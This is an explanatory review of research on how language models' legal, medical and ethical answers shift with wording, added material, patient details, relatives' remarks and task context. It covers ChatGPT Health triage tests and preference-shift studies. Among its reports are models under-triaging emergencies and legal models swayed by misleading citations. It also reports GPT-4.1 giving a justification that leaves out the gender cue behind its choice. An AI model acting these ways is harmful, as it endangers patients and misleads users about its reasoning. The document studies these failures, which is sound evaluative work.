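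*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models and people on 25 difficult legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to align with people's, but varied less. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the best way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. On this evidence, asking models 100 times instead might give roughly the right average but understate how much people disagree.

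The proponents' strongest evidence comes from a newer model. Purushothama and Schneider later worked with Dawson Petersen to collect new human judgements on similar scenarios and test GPT-5 with and without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in the question, but it still did not match people's judgements well. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence about how consistent current reasoning models are. The later results give more support to its second finding, that models are a doubtful guide to what ordinary people think.

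### How much the model has to read and answer

Added material is harder to classify than a change of format, because some of it should change the answer. If a later page of John's policy defines landscaping to include play equipment, a model that ignores that page makes a mistake. But if the lawyer adds ten unrelated questions about the same policy, the answer to the original question should stay the same.

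*Same Scores, Different Decisions*, published in September 2026, tested how unrelated questions affect a model's answers. It used 30 contracts, each with 17 statements that a model had to classify as supported by the contract, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. The researchers tracked one statement per contract. They first showed it alone, then showed it with the other 16 but still asked only about that one. They also asked for all 17 answers, with the tracked statement first in one version and last in another. Ten models received every version three times.

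The table shows the share of answers about the tracked statement that changed at each step. The last column shows the average share that differed when the researchers sent the same request again.

| Model | Other statements shown | All 17 answers requested | Answered last, not first | Nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 4% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
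| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 8% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last column shows how much of the change would probably have happened anyway. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely changed its answer to an identical request, so most of its changes seem to come from the set-up. GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers to identical requests almost as often as it did when the set-up changed. It also returned its answers in alphabetical order whatever order the researchers asked for, so its 11% reflects a different instruction rather than a different order. With only 30 contracts, one statement that changed in all three repeats would add 3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

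In a follow-up with clearer results, four models each answered the same 30 questions twelve times in one fixed set-up and twelve times spread across all four set-ups. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times on 29 questions in the fixed set-up, but on only 23 when the set-up varied. Its average accuracy was still slightly higher when the set-up varied, at 85.3% compared with 82.5%.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra for all 17 answers instead of one, seven of its 90 answers changed, but its score stayed at 75. Three answers went from wrong to right, three went from right to wrong, and one changed from one wrong answer to another. Moving the tracked statement from first to last changed 14 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong.

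Jev did well on consistency, so it matters whether the researchers had a stake in it. TypeSafe AI released Jev commercially on 15 September 2026, and it returns a probability for each option without writing any text. None of the paper's authors lists TypeSafe as an affiliation, and Tang and Zheng class the study's findings on Jev as independent. This is not conclusive, because the main text contains no statement of interests, but the results do not seem promotional. Although Jev was the cheapest and fastest system tested, it was right on 77.4% of the full set of 2,091 judgements, less often than any of the seven language models the researchers reached through commercial services.

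These experiments kept the contract the same, whereas *RGDT-Bench* (2026) varies the text around the relevant clause. One case presents a clause on the duty to return or destroy material, first with supporting passages, then among misleading ones, and then within a longer stretch of the document. The correct decision is the same each time. The design distinguishes models that cannot apply a clause from those that can apply it but miss it in a long document, which matters to a lawyer deciding whether to upload an entire contract.

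Added legal authorities are another risk, because a citation should influence a decision only if it is genuine, in force and relevant. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) found that legal models struggle to tell useful citations from misleading ones and respond to superficial formatting cues. Larger models were more susceptible, possibly because they follow instructions more closely. Medical models, by contrast, reliably benefited from verified sources. A party might therefore change a legal model's answer by adding an outdated but official-looking authority.

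### Details of the parties

Personal details are often legally relevant. For example, a court may have to consider a defendant's age or criminal record when sentencing, but not their ethnicity.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied one personal feature of the case, whether the defendant appeared sympathetic or unsympathetic, and one legal feature, whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Combining these in a 2 × 2 design gave four versions of the case.

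Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment showed a similar pattern. Sympathy did influence the federal judges, and precedent had less effect on them. On these two features, GPT-4o was more consistent than the judges by the definition used here, because it responded to the legal difference but not to the personal one.

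Posner and Saran do not regard this as a success. They tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, with no effect. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary of the study that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, some prompts asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and others told it explicitly to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that experienced judges may depart from strict rules for good reason, because they can recognise when a precedent would produce an injustice.

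That argument has some merit, but it depends on why the sympathetic version affected the judges' decisions. If it led them to notice that the precedent was unjust in this case, they were exercising good judgement. But if they simply liked one defendant more, they treated two people with the same legal claim differently for no legal reason. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also used only one case. Sympathetic details did not change GPT-4o's decisions in that case, but its reversals on the split appeals show that its decisions are not stable in general.

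The experiment also does not show how a model would respond to a party's gender or ethnicity, because it did not vary them. To test this, researchers would change only that detail in many case files and record the direction of every change in the decisions. Suppose a researcher alters only the defendants' names in 1,000 sentencing files and 100 decisions change. If 50 sentences become harsher and 50 more lenient, the model may only be unstable. If 80 become harsher and 20 more lenient, changing the names has produced a net 60 harsher sentences per 1,000. Counting only the changed decisions would give 10% in both cases.

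In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, models appeared more favourable to governments and corporations than people did, which is a reason to run such tests on institutions as well as individuals. The largest gap it describes was on a question about detaining immigrants, where a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. These are comparisons with human opinion, so they do not show that a model would change its decision if an individual and a corporation swapped places in the same dispute.

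The way a party tells the story can also affect a model's answer. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote experts' legal questions as a calm layperson might ask them, and then as a distressed one might. Of three leading models, at least one was almost unaffected, while others were more sensitive. A claimant's distress does not change the legal meaning of a lease, but a rewrite can also blur a fact that does matter, such as the date of a notice. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests whether models respond only to legally relevant changes. One of its prompts makes GPT-5.2 match the facts of a case to each element of a statute and mark any element that the facts do not support. Researchers could use the same procedure to check that two versions of a claimant's story are legally equivalent before treating a changed answer as a fault.

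## How a patient's wording and circumstances change medical recommendations

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison between models and practising physicians. In one test case, a patient having cancer treatment writes that swallowing has been difficult and painful for a week, and asks whether this is a side effect or something more worrying. Most of the physicians advised a visit to a clinician and a test or referral. In a second version, two added words made the patient report "some" difficulty and ask whether it was "likely" a side effect. The physicians' majority advice stayed the same, but GPT-4o and three other models stopped recommending either the visit or the test or referral.

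Wording is only one of the things that can change the advice a model gives a patient. The patient may leave out a material fact, such as no longer being able to keep water down, and the model cannot take it into account unless a follow-up question brings it out. The patient may also play down the pain, sound frightened, or add that a husband or friend thinks it is nothing. The message or the medical record usually gives the patient's gender. The software may make the model choose from a few fixed categories, and the patient then decides whether to follow the advice.

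A patient's inability to drink should make the advice more urgent, while gender should make no difference for most complaints of this kind. It is harder to tell whether tone or a relative's opinion should change the advice. A patient who writes "really painful" may be in worse pain or may just write that way, so researchers who change a message's tone may also change the medical facts.

### Six thousand versions of patients' messages

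Gourabathina and colleagues built 6,232 scenarios from 1,954 cases. The cases came from posts on a Reddit medical forum, cancer patients' questions with summaries of their records, clinical reasoning exercises, and exam-style cases, including many in dermatology. GPT-4o rewrote them in up to four ways. One rewrite swapped the patient's gender and another removed it, and the researchers left out cases that mentioned things like pregnancy or the prostate. The other two changed the tone, but only for the forum posts and the cancer patients' questions. The "colourful" version made the patient more emotional or colloquial, and the "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe". The changes were slight; for example, the colourful version of a question about arm pain after sneezing only adds the word "really".

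Five models answered yes or no to three questions about each scenario:

- Should the patient self-manage at home?
- Should the patient come in to a clinic, urgent care or the emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, scan, referral or other medical resource?

Each model answered three times, and the researchers took its majority answer. Ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience answered the same questions for 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers treated the majority view of the three who read the original text as the correct answer for every version.

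| | Accuracy on original text | Change under colourful wording | Average change where physicians' majority advice held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual physicians | 90.5% | −5.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −10.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −15.9 | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −5.1 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −13.0 | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −3.5 | −1.3 |

Changes are in percentage points. The paper gives the falls under colourful wording for GPT-4o and Qwen. The other figures in that column are approximate and combine the paper's results for the two sources that have tone rewrites. The last column covers all four kinds of rewrite.

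GPT-4o's narrow lead over the physicians on the original text is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct answer was whatever most of the three physicians chose, so each physician's own answer helped set it. With yes-or-no questions, this guarantees the physicians an average score of at least 67%, and their score of 90.5% means that one of the three disagreed with the other two on about 28% of decisions. GPT-4o's answers did not count towards the majority, but the researchers pooled three of its answers. The results suggest that GPT-4o's advice on the original text was close to that of a typical physician in the study.

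GPT-4o's score fell by 10.11 percentage points under colourful wording. At least one in ten of its decisions must therefore have changed, and probably more, since some newly correct answers will have offset newly wrong ones. MedGemma's score fell only slightly, but it was already low. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have scored about 84% to 85%, well above MedGemma's score on the original text.

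Physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points under colourful wording, about as much as Llama's, but most of that fall probably comes from the scoring rather than the wording. The physicians who read the original text helped set the correct answer, while those who read a rewrite did not. When the rewrite only swapped the patient's gender, physicians' accuracy on the same two sources still fell by about 4 points. This scoring problem does not affect the models, so the similar falls do not necessarily contradict the paper's claim that models are more sensitive than physicians.

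Models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. But the same change of tone could lead to more care for one patient and less for another. One patient described stomach pain after a spicy lunch. Physicians saw no need for tests in either version. None of the five models recommended tests on the original text, but all five recommended a test or other resource when the patient sounded less certain. For the patient who had trouble swallowing, similar hedging led models to stop recommending care that was needed. A hospital therefore could not correct for hesitant patients by making a model more cautious overall, since this would help the second patient but worsen the error for the first.

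### When physicians' advice stayed the same

To exclude rewrites that might have changed a message's medical meaning, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same for the original and the rewrite. This removed between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the kind of rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, as the last column of the table shows. When the message sounded uncertain, it lost 9.4 points on the question of whether the patient should come in.

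This is good evidence that models sometimes change their advice when physicians would not. It cannot show that models are less stable than physicians, because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians' advice was stable. Suppose that physicians and a model each change their advice on 15 of 100 cases, and that the two sets of cases are unrelated. Removing the physicians' 15 leaves 85 cases on which they never change their advice, but the model still changes its advice on about 13 of them. The model now looks much less stable, even though the two were equally stable across all 100 cases. The physicians' figure of +0.8 is therefore partly a result of the selection, and a comparison of stability has to use the full set of cases.

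The paper's appendix also describes the models' remaining losses as a conservative lower bound on their sensitivity to surface wording. That claim is too strong, because a rewrite could make a complaint sound slightly more serious, not enough to change a physician's yes or no but enough to change the answer of a model that was already close to switching. The paper is more careful in its list of limitations, which includes the point that an unchanged recommendation does not prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

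### Gender in the same experiment

Changing or removing the patient's gender lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by an average of 15.0 points and Qwen's by 10.4. It lowered the other three models' accuracy by between 2.2 and 3.4 points, and physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of the three questions. These drops in accuracy do not show whether a model treats women worse than men.

Gourabathina and colleagues compared the models' accuracy for patients who were originally female with their accuracy for those who were originally male. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. However, MedGemma was significantly less accurate on whether the originally female patients should come in, both before and after the researchers swapped the genders. The gap stayed with the same cases, which suggests that something about them other than the stated gender made them harder for the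 model. If MedGemma had been biased against women, the gap should have reversed after the swap, because the text then described the originally female patients as men.

### MedPerturb and the problem of measuring change

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a similar conclusion about tone and gender using a different measure. It posed the same three questions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. Its human readers were 36 medical students, though the paper calls them clinicians.

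The researchers compared decisions before and after a rewrite using mutual information, which measures how much the first decision reveals about the second:

mutual information = the sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log( P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) )

Here, a is the decision on the original text, b is the decision on the rewrite, and P(a, b) is the share of cases with that pair of decisions. Suppose a doctor sends 50 of 100 patients to a clinic. If every decision stays the same after the rewrite, mutual information is 1 bit. If ten decisions change, five in each direction, it is about 0.53 bits. If the second decision is unrelated to the first, it is 0.

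On nearly every comparison, the students' decisions had higher mutual information than the models', and the paper concludes that tone and gender influence models more than people. Mutual information is weak evidence for this because its maximum depends on how varied the decisions are. A model that recommends tests for 99 of 100 patients and never changes a decision scores 0.08. The models in this experiment almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources, while the students' decisions varied more. The students could therefore have scored higher even if the models had changed fewer decisions. Measuring how often decisions changed would have avoided this problem. *Sense and Sensitivity* is stronger evidence because it compares accuracy directly.

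In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, GPT-4 turned written cases into simulated doctor-patient conversations, and then into summaries of what the patient had said. The models' overall recommendations hardly changed, but the students' did. When they read a summary, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and allocated about 20% fewer resources. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated text may have hidden or played down relevant symptoms. If so, the students responded sensibly to the information they had. In a clinic where software interviews patients and passes a summary to a clinician, the clinician may be falsely reassured if the summary omits a symptom. The models' stable recommendations don't show that the summaries were complete, since a model that recommends tests for almost everyone will do so even when details are missing.

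### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began to test how urgently it told people to seek care. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. This gave 60 vignettes. They sent each one in 16 forms, which combined four details:

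- the patient was Black, or the message did not mention race;
- the patient was a man or a woman;
- a friend or relative had given an opinion, or nobody had;
- the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance or transport, or did not.

ChatGPT Health had to recommend one of four options: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once. Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette, and they accepted either of two neighbouring levels in the half that were edge cases.

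In the most widely reported result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 64 responses came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The asthma patient was a 36-year-old who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In some responses, ChatGPT Health described a raised carbon dioxide level as a warning sign but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

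After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent all 128 of the added cases to the emergency department. This lowered its under-triage rate from 52% for the original two conditions to 17% for all six. Neither figure is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in real use, because the rate depends on which emergencies the researchers pick. The result does show a serious weakness with at least one condition that becomes dangerous gradually.

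Adding test results made ChatGPT Health's advice more accurate in one case and less accurate in another. By the physicians' standard, a 24-year-old with a sore throat and a slight fever should have stayed at home. ChatGPT Health said so in all 16 responses when the message included a negative strep test and a normal white cell count. Without those results, it recommended seeing a doctor within 48 hours in 13 of 16. That was over-cautious, although the missing strep test was relevant. For the patient with ketoacidosis, it recognised the emergency in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms. When the message also included the blood results that confirmed the diagnosis, it recommended waiting in 5 of 16, often citing the readings that were still normal.

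Laboratory results also affected whether a banner with a link to a crisis line appeared. In one scenario, a patient reported suicidal thoughts that included a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood results. Those results have no bearing on whether such a patient needs the crisis line. In another scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message included results and in 7 of 16 when it did not. Users would have had no way to predict when the banner would appear.

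### What a relative's opinion changed

In edge cases, the recommended level changed significantly more often when a friend's or relative's opinion was added (odds ratio 11.7, 95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The abstract describes these opinions as minimising the patient's symptoms, but according to the paper's methods they included false alarms as well as false reassurance, so the odds ratio does not measure the effect of reassurance alone.

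According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without a remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with one. Shifts were therefore four times as common with a remark. The odds ratio is slightly higher, at about 4.5, because odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds of a shift were 32 to 208 with a remark and 8 to 232 without one.

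The published figure is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the effect within each vignette. Recommendations shift easily in some vignettes and hardly ever in others. Suppose a remark raises the chance of a shift from 1% to 10.6% in one vignette and from 50% to 92% in another. The odds ratio is 11.7 in both. If a researcher pools the two, the chance rises from 25.5% to 51%, and the odds ratio is only about 3. Both calculations are legitimate, but it would be wrong to say that a relative's remark made a shift 11.7 times as likely. The interval is wide because there were only 40 shifts in total.

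Of those 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. In 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, the new recommendation was still acceptable to the physicians. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, the remarks made no significant difference. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 112 responses with a remark and 20 of 112 without one.

Whether these shifts are a fault depends on whether the remark is evidence. If a wife says her husband was confused during the night, she is reporting a symptom, and a model would be wrong to ignore it. A friend who says "it's nothing serious" is only giving an opinion. But the friend, unlike the model, has seen the patient, so a clinician might give the remark a little weight when two levels of urgency are equally reasonable. On that view, many of the individual shifts were defensible.

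Comparing two patients strengthens the case that these changes in recommendations are a fault. If both have a swollen calf after a long flight, and only one has a friend who dismisses it, the friend's guess should not determine who waits two days for a scan to rule out a clot. The remarks in this experiment were deliberately false and contained no observations, so they are better read as a distraction than as useful information. A follow-up could test whether models use such remarks as information or are distracted by them. One group of patients would have a relative who describes something they saw, and another would have a relative who only offers an opinion. A reliable model would respond much more to the observation than to the opinion.

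### Race and gender in the ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender. Among clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health under-triaged patients in 19 of 112 responses when they were presented as Black and 16 of 112 when they were presented as white. The odds ratio was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with anything from about half the odds of under-triage for Black patients to more than seven times the odds. In absolute terms, the under-triage rate for Black patients could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher, so the experiment could not rule out a gap large enough to be a grave problem.

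The experiment had less power to detect the effects of patient details than its 960 responses suggest, because they came from only 30 scenarios. One of the reviewers objected that repeating a vignette with details that rarely change the answer adds little new information. Small groups can also show large differences by chance. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 4 of 8 responses and white patients in 1 of 8. If race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

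The prompts also named race only for Black patients, so the experiment compared messages that mentioned race with messages that did not. This is slightly different from testing whether the model treats Black and white patients alike.

### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in practice. According to Medical Economics, the company mainly objected that people use the service in conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions and add context. The company also said that only a limited number of users had access so far and it was still working on safety before a wider release.

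The objection about follow-up questions has some merit. The prompt in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* told the tool to choose a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask for more information. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer complained that real patients do not write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer freely. The researchers replied that they needed standard prompts so that only the detail under test would vary. They also argued that the tool was unlikely to do better with the incomplete messages that real patients send. This is plausible, but a real conversation also lets a model ask a question that could reveal an emergency. The researchers accepted in the same reply that only a direct test could settle which effect is larger.

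*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) takes up the same criticism. It tested five leading models on 17 scenarios, using both the restrictive template and patient-style messages, and then repeated the original protocol more closely. It argues that making a model reduce graded advice to one letter contributes to the measured failures. It also cites work by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, who found that internal features associated with medical content in openly available models were active while the models read the patient's story, whatever the answer format, but inactive when the models chose a letter.

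Some of ChatGPT Health's responses support this criticism. In one ketoacidosis case, the response gave the letter for seeing a doctor within 48 hours, but the patient would also have read an explanation that included advice to seek emergency care sooner if vomiting persisted. The asthma explanations are harder to excuse, because several described the attack as not looking immediately life-threatening, the same misjudgement as in the letter choice. Format is also a weaker objection to the results about relatives and blood tests, because all the responses used the same answer format, which therefore cannot by itself explain why different versions of a vignette received different advice.

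Newer models also under-triaged some patients in a different test. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on respiratory questions. Of each model's 50 responses to high-risk questions, 4 from ChatGPT-5.5 (8%), 8 from Gemini 3.5 Flash (16%) and 11 from Grok 4.1 (22%) under-triaged the patient. These rates are well below the 52% in the ChatGPT Health test, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so comparing them does not show how much the technology has improved.

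### When members of the public describe their own symptoms

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the model would learn about the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues instead studied members of the public using language models as medical assistants, in a preregistered randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The main finding is the title of a 2025 version, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that people under-report their symptoms and misapply the model's advice even when it is correct.

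What patients tell a model and what they do with its advice are separate sources of inconsistency, and a test that feeds finished vignettes to the model would miss both. Of two people with the same asthma attack, one might mention using the inhaler four times while the other writes only that they are wheezing. A model could give a reasonable answer to each message and still send only the first person to hospital. Making its answers more stable across rewordings would not help the second person, because every version of their message would leave out the inhaler use. The model would have to ask about it. Even if both people receive the right advice, their outcomes can differ if one decides to wait until morning.

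OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is therefore a good reason to test these tools in conversation, but it is not evidence that conversation solves the problem. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses both the Bean study and the ChatGPT Health test in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He argues that the decisive test for such tools will be their performance in real triage, where he thinks human clinicians currently have the advantage. A clinician in the room can, for example, hear that a patient is short of breath without being told.

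## How a model's preferences shift with the context of the decision

Even a clinician who can see and hear the patient will face decisions that more facts would not settle. Suppose an 82-year-old woman with pneumonia wants to go home, but her doctor thinks she would be safer in hospital. She is thinking clearly and understands the risk. Two competent doctors could agree on every fact about her and still advise her differently. One might give more weight to respecting her choice and send her home with antibiotics, while the other might give more weight to her health and press her to stay.

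*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* names four principles that can conflict in medicine: autonomy (the patient's right to decide), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating patients fairly). Legal cases involve similar conflicts. In a bail decision, a defendant's liberty conflicts with other people's safety, and in the Colorado case, free speech conflicted with the state's reasons for restricting access to its records. Statutes and clinical guidelines often list the relevant values without specifying how much each one counts in a particular case.

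A model that decides such a case has to put one value above another, even if its answer mentions neither. The deployment context may influence which one it favours. If Ruth's file reaches the model through a tool for preventing unsafe discharges, where the surrounding text is mostly about risk, the model could recommend admission. It could recommend discharge if a patients' rights adviser submits the same file with text that is mostly about consent.

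### Stated and revealed preferences

In terms borrowed from economics, a language model's stated preference is the principle it endorses when asked in general terms, and its revealed preference is the principle implied by its choices in concrete cases. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the two and suggests that a model infers a guiding principle from the scenario it is given, so a small change in the scenario can lead it to apply a different one. The evidence for this explanation comes entirely from the models' answers, not from an examination of their internal workings.

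They say that a preference deviation occurs when the principle a model is most likely to follow in context differs from the one it is most likely to endorse in general. They also measure the size of the shift in two ways. If A is the principle that the model usually endorses and B is the alternative, the measures are:

absolute difference = | P(A in context) − P(A in general) |

KL divergence = P(A in context) × log( P(A in context) ÷ P(A in general) ) + P(B in context) × log( P(B in context) ÷ P(B in general) )

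Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It grows fastest when a model in context often follows a principle that it almost never endorsed in general.

Suppose a model puts patients' choices above their safety in 90% of its answers to general questions, but in only 50% of concrete cases. The absolute difference is 0.4. The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1), which is about 0.51 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Gu and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, which would give about 0.22. The table compares this example with three others.

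| Chooses A in general | Chooses A in context | Absolute difference | KL divergence (nats) | Does the favoured principle change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 | No, it becomes a tie |
| 99% | 59% | 0.40 | 1.22 | No |
| 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 55% | 45% | 0.10 | 0.02 | Yes |

A shift can therefore be large without changing which principle the model favours, or very small and still change it. Someone relying on the model would need to know both the size of the shift and whether it changed the decision.

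Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions about moral dilemmas, risk, fairness, reciprocity (how to repay good or bad treatment) and a few other subjects. They asked models each question in eleven wordings, then gave them 124 concrete scenarios. The average absolute difference between the general answers and the scenario answers was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 shifted far more on reciprocity, and Gemini shifted more on moral dilemmas.

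The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even when told to choose. It did make choices in the concrete scenarios. A user could therefore have received decisions from the model after it had declined to endorse any principle behind them, and this measure would not have recorded a deviation.

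GPT-4.1's average KL divergence was 0.697 in base-10 units, compared with Gemini's 0.424. These numbers do not support Gu and colleagues' conclusion that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply, because KL divergence and the absolute difference are both calculated from the same answers. KL divergence gives more weight to choices that were rare in the general answers. Two of the 23 questions account for about a third of GPT-4.1's total, and one of them has the highest value the method allows, which depends on a small number (0.001) that the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. Each general question also had only about five scenarios, so one different answer could move the absolute difference by nearly 0.2.

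### Shifts that a steady principle could explain

Some of the deviations are not clearly faults. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a deviation from utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one with the best overall outcome. A strict utilitarian would swerve both times, since two deaths are fewer than five. But the number of deaths is relevant, and the general question covered only one life against five. Someone who thinks causing deaths is justified only when it saves many more lives could give all three answers without changing principle.

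Another general question was whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. Because this question is about how people behave, a model that answers yes isn't committed to making the same choice itself. In the concrete scenarios, the model was assigned the role of Peter or Kate, each attractive and earning $80,000, and had to choose which of two people it liked. GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive person as Peter and the one with the higher income as Kate.

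Only the gender changed between Peter's question and Kate's, so comparing their answers is more informative than comparing either with the answer to the general question. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to justify Kate's choice, the justification it gave was compatibility, with no mention of gender. This is some evidence that the answer reflected a stereotype and that the explanation left out what had changed the answer.

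In a third example, the model's role changed. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees' pay should reflect their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less demanded an equal bonus, the model attributed the demand to a desire to maximise his pay. When the prompt put "you" in the colleague's position, the model chose the explanation that performance is hard to measure. Both questions were about motives, so neither answer contradicts the principle about pay. The double standard could still matter in law, where a model acting for one party might interpret the same conduct more kindly than a model acting for the other.

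Some tests in the set change only the wording. In one, a doctor chooses between treatments for 300 people with a deadly disease, and the prompt describes the same result either as 100 people saved or as 200 people dying. A consistent model should make the same choice both times. The averages combine tests like this with scenarios that change material facts, so 0.37 is not an estimate of how far the models depart from their principles without good reason. Gu and colleagues accept that sensitivity to context can be useful, but think it less desirable in legal judgment.

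### The same choices in five contexts

A better test keeps the choice the same and changes only the task around it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. In four of the five contexts, the model had to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. The fifth, neutral context contained only the question. The model could reason for a few hundred words before choosing. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

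In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits, such as which has "better vibes", and two objective ones, life expectancy and democracy. In the second, they chose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50. The list included averting one death in a given region, receiving or owing money, saving animals, curing Alzheimer's disease, and preventing an AI system's shutdown.

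| Model | Country comparisons that shifted | Outcome ranks that shifted | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 2.15-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 2.33-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.49-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 3.68-fold |
| Overall | 111 of 300 (37%) | 21.9% | 2.47-fold |

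The 37% in the second column is the share of comparisons (111 of 300) in which a model's choices between countries differed between two contexts by more than chance would explain, not the share of choices that changed. Each comparison covers one model and one trait. If context made no difference, about 15 of the 300 comparisons would still pass this test.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested whether paraphrasing the instructions or changing the temperature would shift preferences as much as changing the context. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant shifts in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for temperature, the latter being about the rate expected by chance. They ran this check on only one model, but the difference is large.

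Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to factual questions about life expectancy shifted significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts. A country's life expectancy does not depend on whether someone is writing an essay or a Reddit post, so this cannot be a reasonable change in how the model weighs values. Claude was also the most sensitive to context overall, and the smallest Llama was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but greater capability did not prevent the problem here.

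The exchange rates in the last column come from a statistical model that gives every outcome two numbers. One is its utility (μ), which is higher when the language model chooses it more often. The other (σ) represents how much its appeal varies from one choice to the next. In the usual form of this model, the chance of choosing A over B is:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ of A − μ of B) ÷ √(σ² of A + σ² of B) )

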